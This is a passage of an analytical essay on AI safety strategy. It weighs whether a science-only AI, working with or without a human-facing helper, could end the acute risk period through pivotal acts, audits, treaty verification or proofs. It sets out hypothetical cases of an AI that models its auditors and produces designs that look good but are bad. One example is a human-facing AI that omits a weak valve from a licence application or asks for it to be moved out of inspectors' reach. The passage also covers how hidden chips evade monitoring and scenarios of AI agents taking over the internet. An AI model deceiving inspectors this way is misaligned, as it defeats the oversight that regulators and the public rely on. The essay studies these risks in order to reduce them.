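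Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Other commenters objected that software able to recognise a dangerous AI would probably be complicated enough for that AI to hack, and that it was unclear what a device in the United States should do about a suspicious computer in China.

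Commenters on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* also disagreed about whether safety ever comes from a single decisive step. One compared AI to a nuclear power plant, where engineers prevent accidents with many layers of protection and rarely need a heroic rescue. Another replied that general rules about complex systems reveal little about advanced AI, which has no close precedent, and that people who rely on such a rule in a case where it fails die.

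Yudkowsky's questions are fair, because the immune system would need at least as much power over other countries as many of the acts Critch opposes. But his own example leaves the aftermath just as vague. Governments whose GPUs had been melted could treat the attack as an act of war, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Critch's objection about fear also applies before anyone has built anything, since a rumour alone of such a plan could start a race.

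A pivotal process would bring back much of the adoption gap that a pivotal act was supposed to avoid. The web's change of key agreement is an encouraging example of several institutions acting together without threats. But it took nine years to get from the first test to half of the traffic, and none of the companies involved had to give up anything valuable, whereas limits on AI would require developers to stop making their most profitable product.

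### How much does each route depend on understanding people?

The routes differ in who has to agree, and in what somebody has to understand about them.

| Route | Who has to agree beforehand | What somebody has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Broad adoption | Nearly every user | Why each group hesitates |
| Concentrated deployment | A few companies or agencies | Their interests, and what users will tolerate |
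| Unilateral action with legal authority | A court or government | The law, and what the public will accept |
| Unilateral action without it | Only the people carrying it out | Whether the plan can stay secret, and how others will react |

Deploying a science-only AI's technology without anyone else's consent could require more understanding of people than any other plan. To keep the plan secret, its organisers would have to know what rivals were watching for and which employees might talk. They would also have to predict whether governments would accept the result, try to reverse it or retaliate. An AI without models of humans could design the machines and still fail to predict that using them would start a war. Its operators would have to make those judgements themselves, probably in a hurry and with little advice, because consulting more people would endanger the secret.

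Deploying a fix through a few actors requires much less of this knowledge. Chrome's team had to find out which manufacturers' equipment was failing and ask them to fix it. A science-only AI could reduce even that work by designing a fix that fits existing equipment and falls back safely when it doesn't. But this works only where a few actors already control a default and have a reason to change it. Browser makers could switch their users to new encryption because they already supplied the software. Nobody has comparable control over every company and government that might train a dangerous AI.

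## Does human-facing help with deployment undo the safety benefit?

A developer could try to get round the adoption gap by using two AIs. A science-only AI would produce the designs, and a human-facing AI would write the licence applications, answer the regulators and talk to buyers. But the second system could bring back the danger that the first was meant to avoid.

### Why it is easier to audit an AI that knows nothing about people

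In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. Its operators first run it in a closed test environment on data from invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The operators must then decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether human-facing help undoes the safety benefit depends on what the AI knows. If it knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that people like, which can be easier than finding a good one. The operators would struggle to notice, because they rely on the same human judgement that the AI has learned to satisfy. They have lost what Kumar and Garrabrant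 call an independent audit. The paper compares the AI to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, so that a high score is weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, shows how much this could matter:

P(good | looks good) = ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

Here g is the share of designs that are good, a is the chance that a good design looks good, and b is the chance that a bad one does. If an AI produces 1,000 designs, 10% of them are good, and 90% of the good ones look good, then 90 good designs pass the audit. The number of bad ones that pass depends on b.

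| Chance that a bad design looks good | Bad designs that pass | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 67% |
| 20% | 180 | 33% |
| 50% | 450 | 17% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that an audit can become nearly worthless even if the designs get no worse. In the last row, approval raises the chance that a design is good from 10% to only 17%.

Keeping the AI ignorant of people only partly solves the problem. When auditors reject a design, developers usually change the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system whose mistakes they cannot see. Asking the same system for another design is harmless, since the 67% stays the same. Kumar and Garrabrant consider the pressure from repeated rejections much weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its auditors. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information,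 so 20 verdicts could pick out at most one design from about a million. An AI with a good model of its auditors could consult that model far more often before anyone saw a design.

The same ignorance also makes an AI worse at manipulating people, breaking into secure systems and hiding what it is doing.

### What developers give up by avoiding human models

In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed an important drawback of this approach. People can train an AI by judging only its results, or they can also judge how it reached them. Judging results need not teach the AI much about people, and sometimes a computer can do it. But if overseers judge the AI's reasoning, it will learn what they approve of. A developer who wants to keep all human models out of the AI therefore has to give up a lot of oversight, and the AI may reach its answers in strange and dangerous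 ways.

Shah at first thought that oversight would make less difference to what a physics AI learned about people, but Garrabrant changed Shah's mind. Shah then guessed that judging a physics AI's reasoning might increase the AI's information about people tenfold, though he admitted that he had made up the number. For a sales or marketing AI, the increase might be 1%, because the task already involves so much information about people. He still preferred to keep the oversight, which he thought could make AI much safer.

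Garrabrant was more pessimistic about what overseers could detect. He suggested that researchers might, with 20 years of work, learn to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about people meant to help or manipulate them. A ban on all thoughts about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

Overseeing the AI's reasoning should make more of its designs good in the first place. The Bayes example gives a rough idea of how large that improvement must be for Shah's argument to hold. If half of the bad designs look good, the share of good designs has to rise from 10% to about 53% before an approved design is as trustworthy as it was when only 5% of bad ones looked good. That is a very large improvement, though someone as optimistic about oversight as Shah might expect it.

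Neither of them thought the science-only approach was likely to work. Shah accepted that it could be safer for systems somewhat more capable than people, but he was much more afraid of it for far more capable ones. Such a system might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who control those resources.

### Drafting applications for regulators

Human-facing AI already does some downstream work, most visibly paperwork. Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it must send the FDA an application that summarises its laboratory and animal studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) had an AI tool rewrite these summaries for two old applications from Takeda. The tool took 3.7 hours for one and 2.6 hours for the other. Experienced writers estimated that each would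 take a person about 100 hours. All the authors worked for Takeda or the tool's maker, and the model dates from 2024.

The drafts had serious faults. The tool got numbers wrong, confused an increase with a decrease, and reported that effects grew with the dose in studies where they did not. Eser and colleagues also report that the drafts always left out a mandatory analysis of the dose formulation. Their definition of a critical regulatory error includes this omission, yet they say they found no such errors.

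The tool was worst at drawing attention to the most important findings. In the toxicology summary for one application, it earned 6.7% of the available marks for this, because it described methods at length and neglected results. This is a serious fault for an audit, because a regulator uses the summary to decide where to look in the studies, which ran to 18,870 pages for that application.

Checking the drafts uses up much of the time saved. Merck (2025) reports that its AI platform cut the work on the first draft of a clinical study report from 180 hours to 80 and halved the errors. That 56% saving is much smaller than Takeda's 97%, probably in part because Merck's figure includes human review. In a randomised trial of 17 doctors at Kyoto University Hospital (*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*), those who corrected AI drafts finished discharge summaries about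 a minute sooner than those who started from scratch. With so few doctors, that difference could easily be chance, and the AI group took longer over referrals.

Reactor designers have begun to use similar tools. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), a tool from the company Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert judged it about as good as expected for a first version. The tool had some trouble telling a safety limit from an ordinary operating range, which matters a great deal in a reactor licence.

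The Department of Energy (2026) says AI could cut both drafting and regulatory review by as much as half. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), where that figure appears, is a plan for testing such a tool and does not report results. The plan is sensible. Experts who had no part in writing the original safety document would compare it with the AI's version, and government staff would then carry out a mock review.

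Even perfect drafting would save little time on a drug. Insilico's timetable for rentosertib runs 48 months from the first Phase 3 patient to approval, and only three of those are for preparing the application. Clinical Leader's *Beyond Faster Drafts*, a summary of a white paper by a contract research company, says many teams find that quicker drafts don't shorten their timelines, because reviews and handovers stay the same.

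Regulators can use AI too. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that it is already speeding up reviews at the NRC. The Department of Energy also plans to have an AI reviewer check AI-written applications before anyone submits them. This could save far more time than drafting does, but it creates a new problem for the audit. If two independent checks each miss 5% of bad designs, only 0.25% get past both, but if the second check uses a similar model and makes the same mistakes as the first, up to 5% get through.

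### How persuasive is AI?

Besides handling paperwork, a human-facing AI could persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. The participants lived in Britain and the study drew on 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to each person had smaller effects.

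The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* (Beckwith) describes a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that even accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A regulator could therefore check every sentence of an application and still misunderstand the design.

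In some tests, AI has also persuaded better than people do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which chatbots moved people's views on immigration by an average of 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 for human advocates. The comparison favours the chatbots, because they held a conversation while the human advocates appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites other work in which AI did better than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade.

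These experiments measured the political opinions of ordinary people, who lost nothing if they were wrong. A utility deciding whether to buy a reactor has much more at stake, and a more persuasive chatbot would not have lowered the cost of the Utah plant. Persuasive AI might do more to increase the use of treatments like oral rehydration salts, where many health care providers were wrong about what their patients wanted.

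### Four ways to divide the work

A developer can divide the work between the two systems and their operators in several ways:

| Who does the downstream work | How knowledge of people could reach the design | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Through their instructions and rejections | People who examine the design directly |
| People with a weaker human-facing AI | The same, plus any of its advice that they pass on | People, who may be tempted to read its summary instead |
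| An equally capable human-facing AI | Through changes that it asks for | People, but only if they ignore its account |
| Two AIs that exchange information freely | Directly, in any message | Nobody who is independent of both |

Suppose the science-only AI designs a reactor with a weak valve. If people do the rest of the work alone, engineers examine the drawings and have a fair chance of noticing the weak valve. The AI has not hidden it, because it does not know what engineers tend to overlook.

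A weaker human-facing AI might write the application and mention the valve only on page 180, much as Takeda's tool buried important results. This could mislead a hurried inspector. But the drawings would be unchanged, so anyone who goes back to them could still find the fault.

An equally capable human-facing AI could find the weak valve itself. If its developer had trained it to win approvals, it might also work out that inspectors rarely test that part and leave the weakness out of the application. It could even send the science-only AI a request that looked purely technical, asking it to move the valve somewhere harder to reach. The developer would also own a very capable AI with detailed models of people, which the science-only proposal was meant to avoid.

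If the two systems exchange information freely, the science-only AI can learn what inspectors test and skimp on whatever they don't. Its designs then become harder to audit, even if people study the drawings carefully. Garrabrant's simple ban on thinking about people would also stop working, because such thinking would be part of the system's normal job.

### Keeping the audit independent

The valve example suggests that the order of the work matters a lot. If people audit the design before a human-facing AI has written anything about it, the AI's eloquence cannot affect their verdict. The developer also has to control what goes back to the science-only AI. A purely technical requirement, like those for the meningitis vaccine, is fairly safe to pass on. But the science-only AI would learn quite a lot about people from a comment like "Inspectors found the last version alarming", and from 100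 such comments it could learn what inspectors like to see.

Machine checks can protect the audit even when people are easy to persuade. In the worst row of the Bayes table, half of the bad designs look good, and only 17% of the designs that pass the audit are good. Adding a mechanical test that every good design passes and only 1% of bad ones do would raise that share to about 95%, if the test's mistakes are independent of the auditors'. A proof checker is one such test. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) applies a similar idea to clinical trial reports. A language model helps find and extract the numbers, and separate programs check the arithmetic and logic.

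But a mechanical test covers only what somebody has specified. A program can detect that two tables give different counts of the patients who took a drug, but that won't show whether the trial measured the right thing. If the human-facing AI also writes the specification, it can leave out a requirement that the design doesn't meet. So people would have to write the specification themselves, or at least check it as carefully as the design.

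A developer could also limit the human-facing AI to modest tasks such as drafting and translation. This would probably help, but choosing a small model is not enough. Beckwith reports that even small, openly available chatbots can persuade people effectively, and the Hackenburg experiments suggest that training affects persuasiveness more than size does. It would be safer to choose a model that nobody had trained to persuade people, and to keep it from talking to the officials who approve the design.

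### How much danger does the second AI add?

More than a billion people already use AI systems that model humans. An optimist can argue that asking one of these systems to write a licence application adds very little danger, because the system exists anyway. A pessimist can reply that combining it with a science-only AI is only as safe as the less safe of the two systems.

Both arguments can start from the same numbers. Suppose that the science-only AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the human-facing AI has a 10% chance, and that the two are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is:

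1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9%

Making the science-only AI perfectly safe would reduce the combined danger only to 10%, which supports the pessimist. The optimist has a better case if the human-facing AI will be in use whatever the developer does, because adding the science-only AI then raises the danger by 0.9 percentage points.

The optimist's calculation assumes that the human-facing AI doesn't become more dangerous. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that edits an application for a vaccine. It is much less reasonable if the AI gains access to designs for, say, machines that build things atom by atom, because an AI that could previously only mislead people could then mislead them about a powerful technology.

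Kumar and Garrabrant would probably be wary of a compromise. They recommend deciding early whether a project will model people, since modelling them badly may be worse than modelling them very well or not at all. But their advice is about designing a single system, and a separate helper that never sends anything back to the science-only AI need not change what that AI knows.

A developer in a hurry would be tempted to let the human-facing helper send objections directly to the science-only AI. Suppose a regulator, a supplier and a buyer raise 50 objections between them, and an engineer working alone needs a day to turn each one into a technical requirement that reveals nothing about the person who made it. That would take 50 days. Two AIs in direct contact might deal with all the objections in an afternoon, but the science-only AI would then have information about what worries regulators,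 suppliers and buyers.

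## Could science-only AI end the acute risk period in time?

A science-only AI that works without a human-facing partner keeps its safety advantage, but people have to do all the persuading themselves. Whether they could do it fast enough depends on what would end the acute risk period and how much time they have left.

### MIRI's chain of reasoning

In 2017 MIRI worked backwards from a good long-run future to what AI developers should do first. Humanity would need a stable period to work out what it wants, because rushing that decision would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. That period can begin only after the acute risk period ends, which requires a technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have AI carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. The AI should have only the abilities those tasks need, and its developers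 should have a large enough lead to spend time on safety. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that this was how MIRI thought success would most likely happen, and that MIRI was not planning to build such an AI itself.

The chain goes straight from having the technology to using it. MIRI lists some human requirements, such as trustworthy leadership and tight security, but they concern the project that builds the AI. No step covers persuading governments, rival companies or anyone else to approve, install or tolerate the technology.

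It is hard to tell how serious this omission is, because MIRI did not name the technologies. MIRI told one reader that some of these topics were "reasonably sensitive". The reader later asked which technologies it meant, and guessed enhanced human intelligence and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer).

### Five ways to end the period

Researchers have proposed several ways to end the acute risk period, and they differ enormously in how many people have to cooperate.

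| Way to end the period | Technical part | Human part | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping other projects without consent | Machines or software that can disable them | Keeping the plan secret, surviving the reaction | One developer or government |
| Verified international agreement | Tracking AI chips and checking their use | Negotiating terms and enforcing them | Two governments at first, then nearly all |
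| Defences strong enough to hold | Secure software, vaccines, clean air | Paying for them and installing them | Millions of organisations |
| Solved alignment | Making an AI reliably do what people intend | Getting developers to use the method and owners not to attack | Everyone able to build dangerous AI |
| Enhanced human abilities | Genetics, brain implants or brain emulation | Finding volunteers, winning approval | A few people, or a whole generation |

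A pivotal act needs the fewest people, but carrying one out may be complicated. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves gradually, the first owner of a very capable system won't have microscopic machines that can melt chips. The owner would instead have to sabotage rival projects through their software and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war.

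A science-only AI could design many defences, but organisations often fail to install even free fixes, and an attacker can look for organisations that haven't installed them.

Solving alignment would remove the danger of an AI that pursues its own goals, but not the danger of an owner who gives it terrible orders. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the number of owners will grow until one of them attacks, because whoever strikes first would probably win. A commenter replied that if a first strike works so well, a pivotal act should work too. The author accepted this but feared that the worst owner would act first, since decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

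Enhancing human abilities looks much too slow. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed AI scenarios, discussed the idea after publishing *AI 2040: Plan A*. One of the scenario's authors thought that greatly raising everyone's intelligence within 30 years was almost impossible, because most people would first have to stop finding the technology abhorrent. A few enhanced people might come sooner, but a child born in 2028 would not turn 25 until 2053. The author also pointed out that enhanced people might build dangerous AI faster.

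An agreement needs many fewer people than defences do, and it doesn't require anyone to attack a rival. MIRI's own technical governance team now proposes such an agreement.

### Making an agreement easier to check

A government that stops developing AI while its rival secretly continues will lose its lead. If each side can check what the other is doing, both have less reason to fear stopping. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives a Cold War precedent, in which new ways to verify missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear weapons. A change of leadership in Moscow surely helped too.

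*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about four times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware at a monitored site.

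*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the checking into three jobs: watching how monitored chips behave, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced ones. Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, or 625 times the proposed limit of 16 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

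Inspectors can also use sales records and informants. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, so the untracked 1.5% would be about 300,000. That would fill 30 data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

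Much of the equipment for monitoring chips is not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a chip was doing. The full version of the MIRI team's paper (2025) warns that owners could probably hack today's remote monitors. Until that changes, inspectors would have to stay on site or switch the chips off.

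*Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years. Harack and colleagues think nobody could verify rules for data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Some of this work has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a test site where a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment on H100 servers and publishes the failures.

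A science-only AI would be well suited to this work. It could design chips that reveal tampering, or methods that prove a company followed the rules without exposing its secrets. It could also supply machine-checked proofs of the designs, so that Chinese engineers would not have to trust an American AI. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* recommends faster progress on lie detectors, but these would be off limits to a science-only AI because they need a very good model of people.

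#### What cheaper checking buys

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause between two countries could last. In the model, one country starts six months behind. If the leader stopped, the other country would need 12 months to catch up, because it could no longer copy the leader's newest advances. The leader could use that time to respond if it discovered cheating. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years a secret project would need only 5.7 months to catch up. As the time to respond shrinks, each side needs more monitoring, and the deal holds only while the burden of monitoring is no greater than what either country gains from the deal.

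| Conditions | How long the deal can hold |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Gan's basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |

In this example, engineers who halved the cost of monitoring would add about 13 months to the pause without changing anyone's mind. The deal would still last only about half as long as the five-year pause in Plan A. Gan's numbers come from a scenario, not measurements. Gan also assumes computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a deal that also limited new chips should last longer.

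Chip monitoring also cannot detect new ideas for better algorithms, which would let the same chips train a more capable AI. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into such algorithms as well.

#### What it leaves to negotiators

In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress). Verification directly addresses this objection. Later that month the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November (Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November their presidents agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Harack and colleagues rate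 AI weapons as the hardest area to verify, even after five years of preparation.

Even with better monitors, the United States and China would still have to agree on what the deal should say. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) favors coordination with China but calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that the two countries still have to find verification methods they both accept.

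Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China paused too, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. They think the two governments could bring nearly everyone else into the agreement, but say the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Is there enough time?

A technical solution can end the acute risk period only if:

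design time + downstream time < time left

The three months to two years that Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 begin when the first dangerously capable AI arrives, so people who start preparing now have longer.

More recent forecasts give little reason to expect much time. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. Gan uses another AI Futures Project figure, an 18-month gap between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses scientists in every field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it now helps build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet. That would be enormously expensive, though far less severe than extinction.

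Downstream work rarely fits into such a short time, even when it goes well:

| Downstream work | Months |
|---|---|
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, from design to emergency authorisation | 11 |
| New web encryption, from Chrome's default to half of Cloudflare's human traffic | 19 |
| Ozone, from the discovery of the hole to the Montreal Protocol | 28 |
| Rentosertib, from the first Phase 3 patient to planned approval | 48 |
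| Verification of rules for data centres, as Harack and colleagues estimate | 60 |

None of these would fit into three months, and only the vaccine and the encryption would fit into two years. Both had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. The vaccine's makers faced an obvious emergency and had almost unlimited money, and the browser companies gave up nothing valuable.

To see when the choice of AI would matter, suppose that a monitoring system takes 12 months to design and 12 to build and install, and that governments need 18 months to agree to use it.

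| Help available | Design | Building | Agreement | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 12 | 12 | 18 | 42 |
| Science-only AI, instant design | 0 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Human-facing AI that also halves negotiating time | 0 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Science-only AI, talks begin a year before the design | 0 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

If two years are left, the science-only AI is too slow and the human-facing one is just fast enough. But people who start negotiating a year early do better than either, even without an AI that understands people. The 100 Days Mission for vaccines relies on the same kind of head start. Starting early would be harder with AI, because governments would have to negotiate over a danger that many of them doubt and equipment that doesn't exist yet.

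People can also increase the time left. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment. So even a temporary agreement could give a slower solution enough time to work.

### The theorem-proving test

All of this would matter less if a purely technical result could save the world without any downstream work. This is why an AI that only proved theorems interested Yudkowsky so much. He told Ngo that if such an AI could save the world, the idea would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue".

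He illustrated it with a story about aliens who promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a computer-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. People could then try to build a fairly shallow AI that had practised on huge numbers of proofs and knew about little else. The aliens are essential because they handle everything that comes after the proof. They want it, can check it, and already have something that will end the danger.

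AI has since become very good at mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November mathematicians got a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that was made with AI. If proofs alone could end the acute risk period, we should see some sign of it by now.

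The clearest effects outside mathematics have been in computer security, where AI results ended the HAWK signature scheme and sped up the move to new encryption. But many organisations still have to replace their encryption, and none of these results makes it harder to build a dangerous AI.

A more useful theorem may still turn up. One that showed how to make any AI safe would be far more valuable than the Riemann hypothesis, but developers would still have to use it. Leading AI models also learn from human writing, so their success in mathematics doesn't show that an AI without human models could do as well. Yudkowsky doubted that the abilities would stay separate, comparing the idea to a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones.

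### Could it make the danger worse?

Hubinger's main strategic worry about STEM AI was that it would advance technology without advancing alignment. Unlike every other proposal he compared, it could not help people make the next AI safe, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, and alignment research involves thinking about what people want. The result could be what he calls a vulnerable world, in which new technology makes advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be safe. He suggested steering the system towards technologies that might help with alignment, such as brain emulation, but was unsure whether this would work.

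The adoption gap makes his worry more serious. People will buy a faster chip without being persuaded, whereas most safety technologies mainly benefit people who don't pay for them. If a science-only AI invented both, the chip would probably spread first. In the invented example, a science-only AI finishes in 30 months, which is soon enough if 36 months are left. If its chips bring the danger forward by eight months, it finishes two months too late. Its owners could avoid this by having it design only monitoring equipment and defences, but that would mean turning down a great deal of money.

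### Does one step have to be decisive?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks the search for a pivotal act is misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that safe AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by convincingly demonstrating the risk, and by using up opportunities that a dangerous AI could otherwise exploit to grow. He also thinks ordinary political influence is more likely than a laboratory with overwhelming power to restrict dangerous AI, and that existing states would rightly see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence.

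Small improvements can add up. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, or 41% over five years. Five measures that each cut the yearly risk by a fifth would together reduce it to about 3.3%, or 15% over five years, even though no single measure would be decisive. If people took three years to adopt them, however, the five-year risk would be 32%, so the adoption gap would cancel most of the benefit.

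Christiano's view strengthens the case for science-only AI because the AI would no longer have to produce one world-saving invention. It could contribute better security and monitoring while people and other systems did the rest. However, it could do little of the alignment research that comes first on his list. Christiano also expects that a ban on powerful AI would need a kind of cooperation that has often failed when the stakes were clearer, and he says COVID-19 lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to a new challenge.

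### Does slow adoption also delay the danger?

If organisations take decades to adopt new technology, they might take decades to adopt dangerous AI too. That would reduce some risks, because an AI cannot misuse control of power stations or armies if nobody has given it that control.

But a single adopter may be enough to cause harm, while defences may protect people only if nearly everyone adopts them. No company had to reorganise its business around OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face. Christiano estimates that a world full of AI-controlled robots would be less than a year further away than one in which AI worked only in research, so waiting for visible adoption would give little extra warning. Slow diffusion probably delays AI's economic effects, but it delays defences at least as much.

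The remaining objection is that human-facing AI would face the same obstacles. It could not make a patient's lungs scar faster to finish a trial, or install monitoring equipment in a data centre by talking to the owner. In the invented example, building still takes 12 months whichever AI helps. The human-facing AI finishes in 21 months and the science-only AI in 30, so the nine months saved by understanding people change the outcome only if the time left is between those two figures. Otherwise, both finish in time or both are too late.
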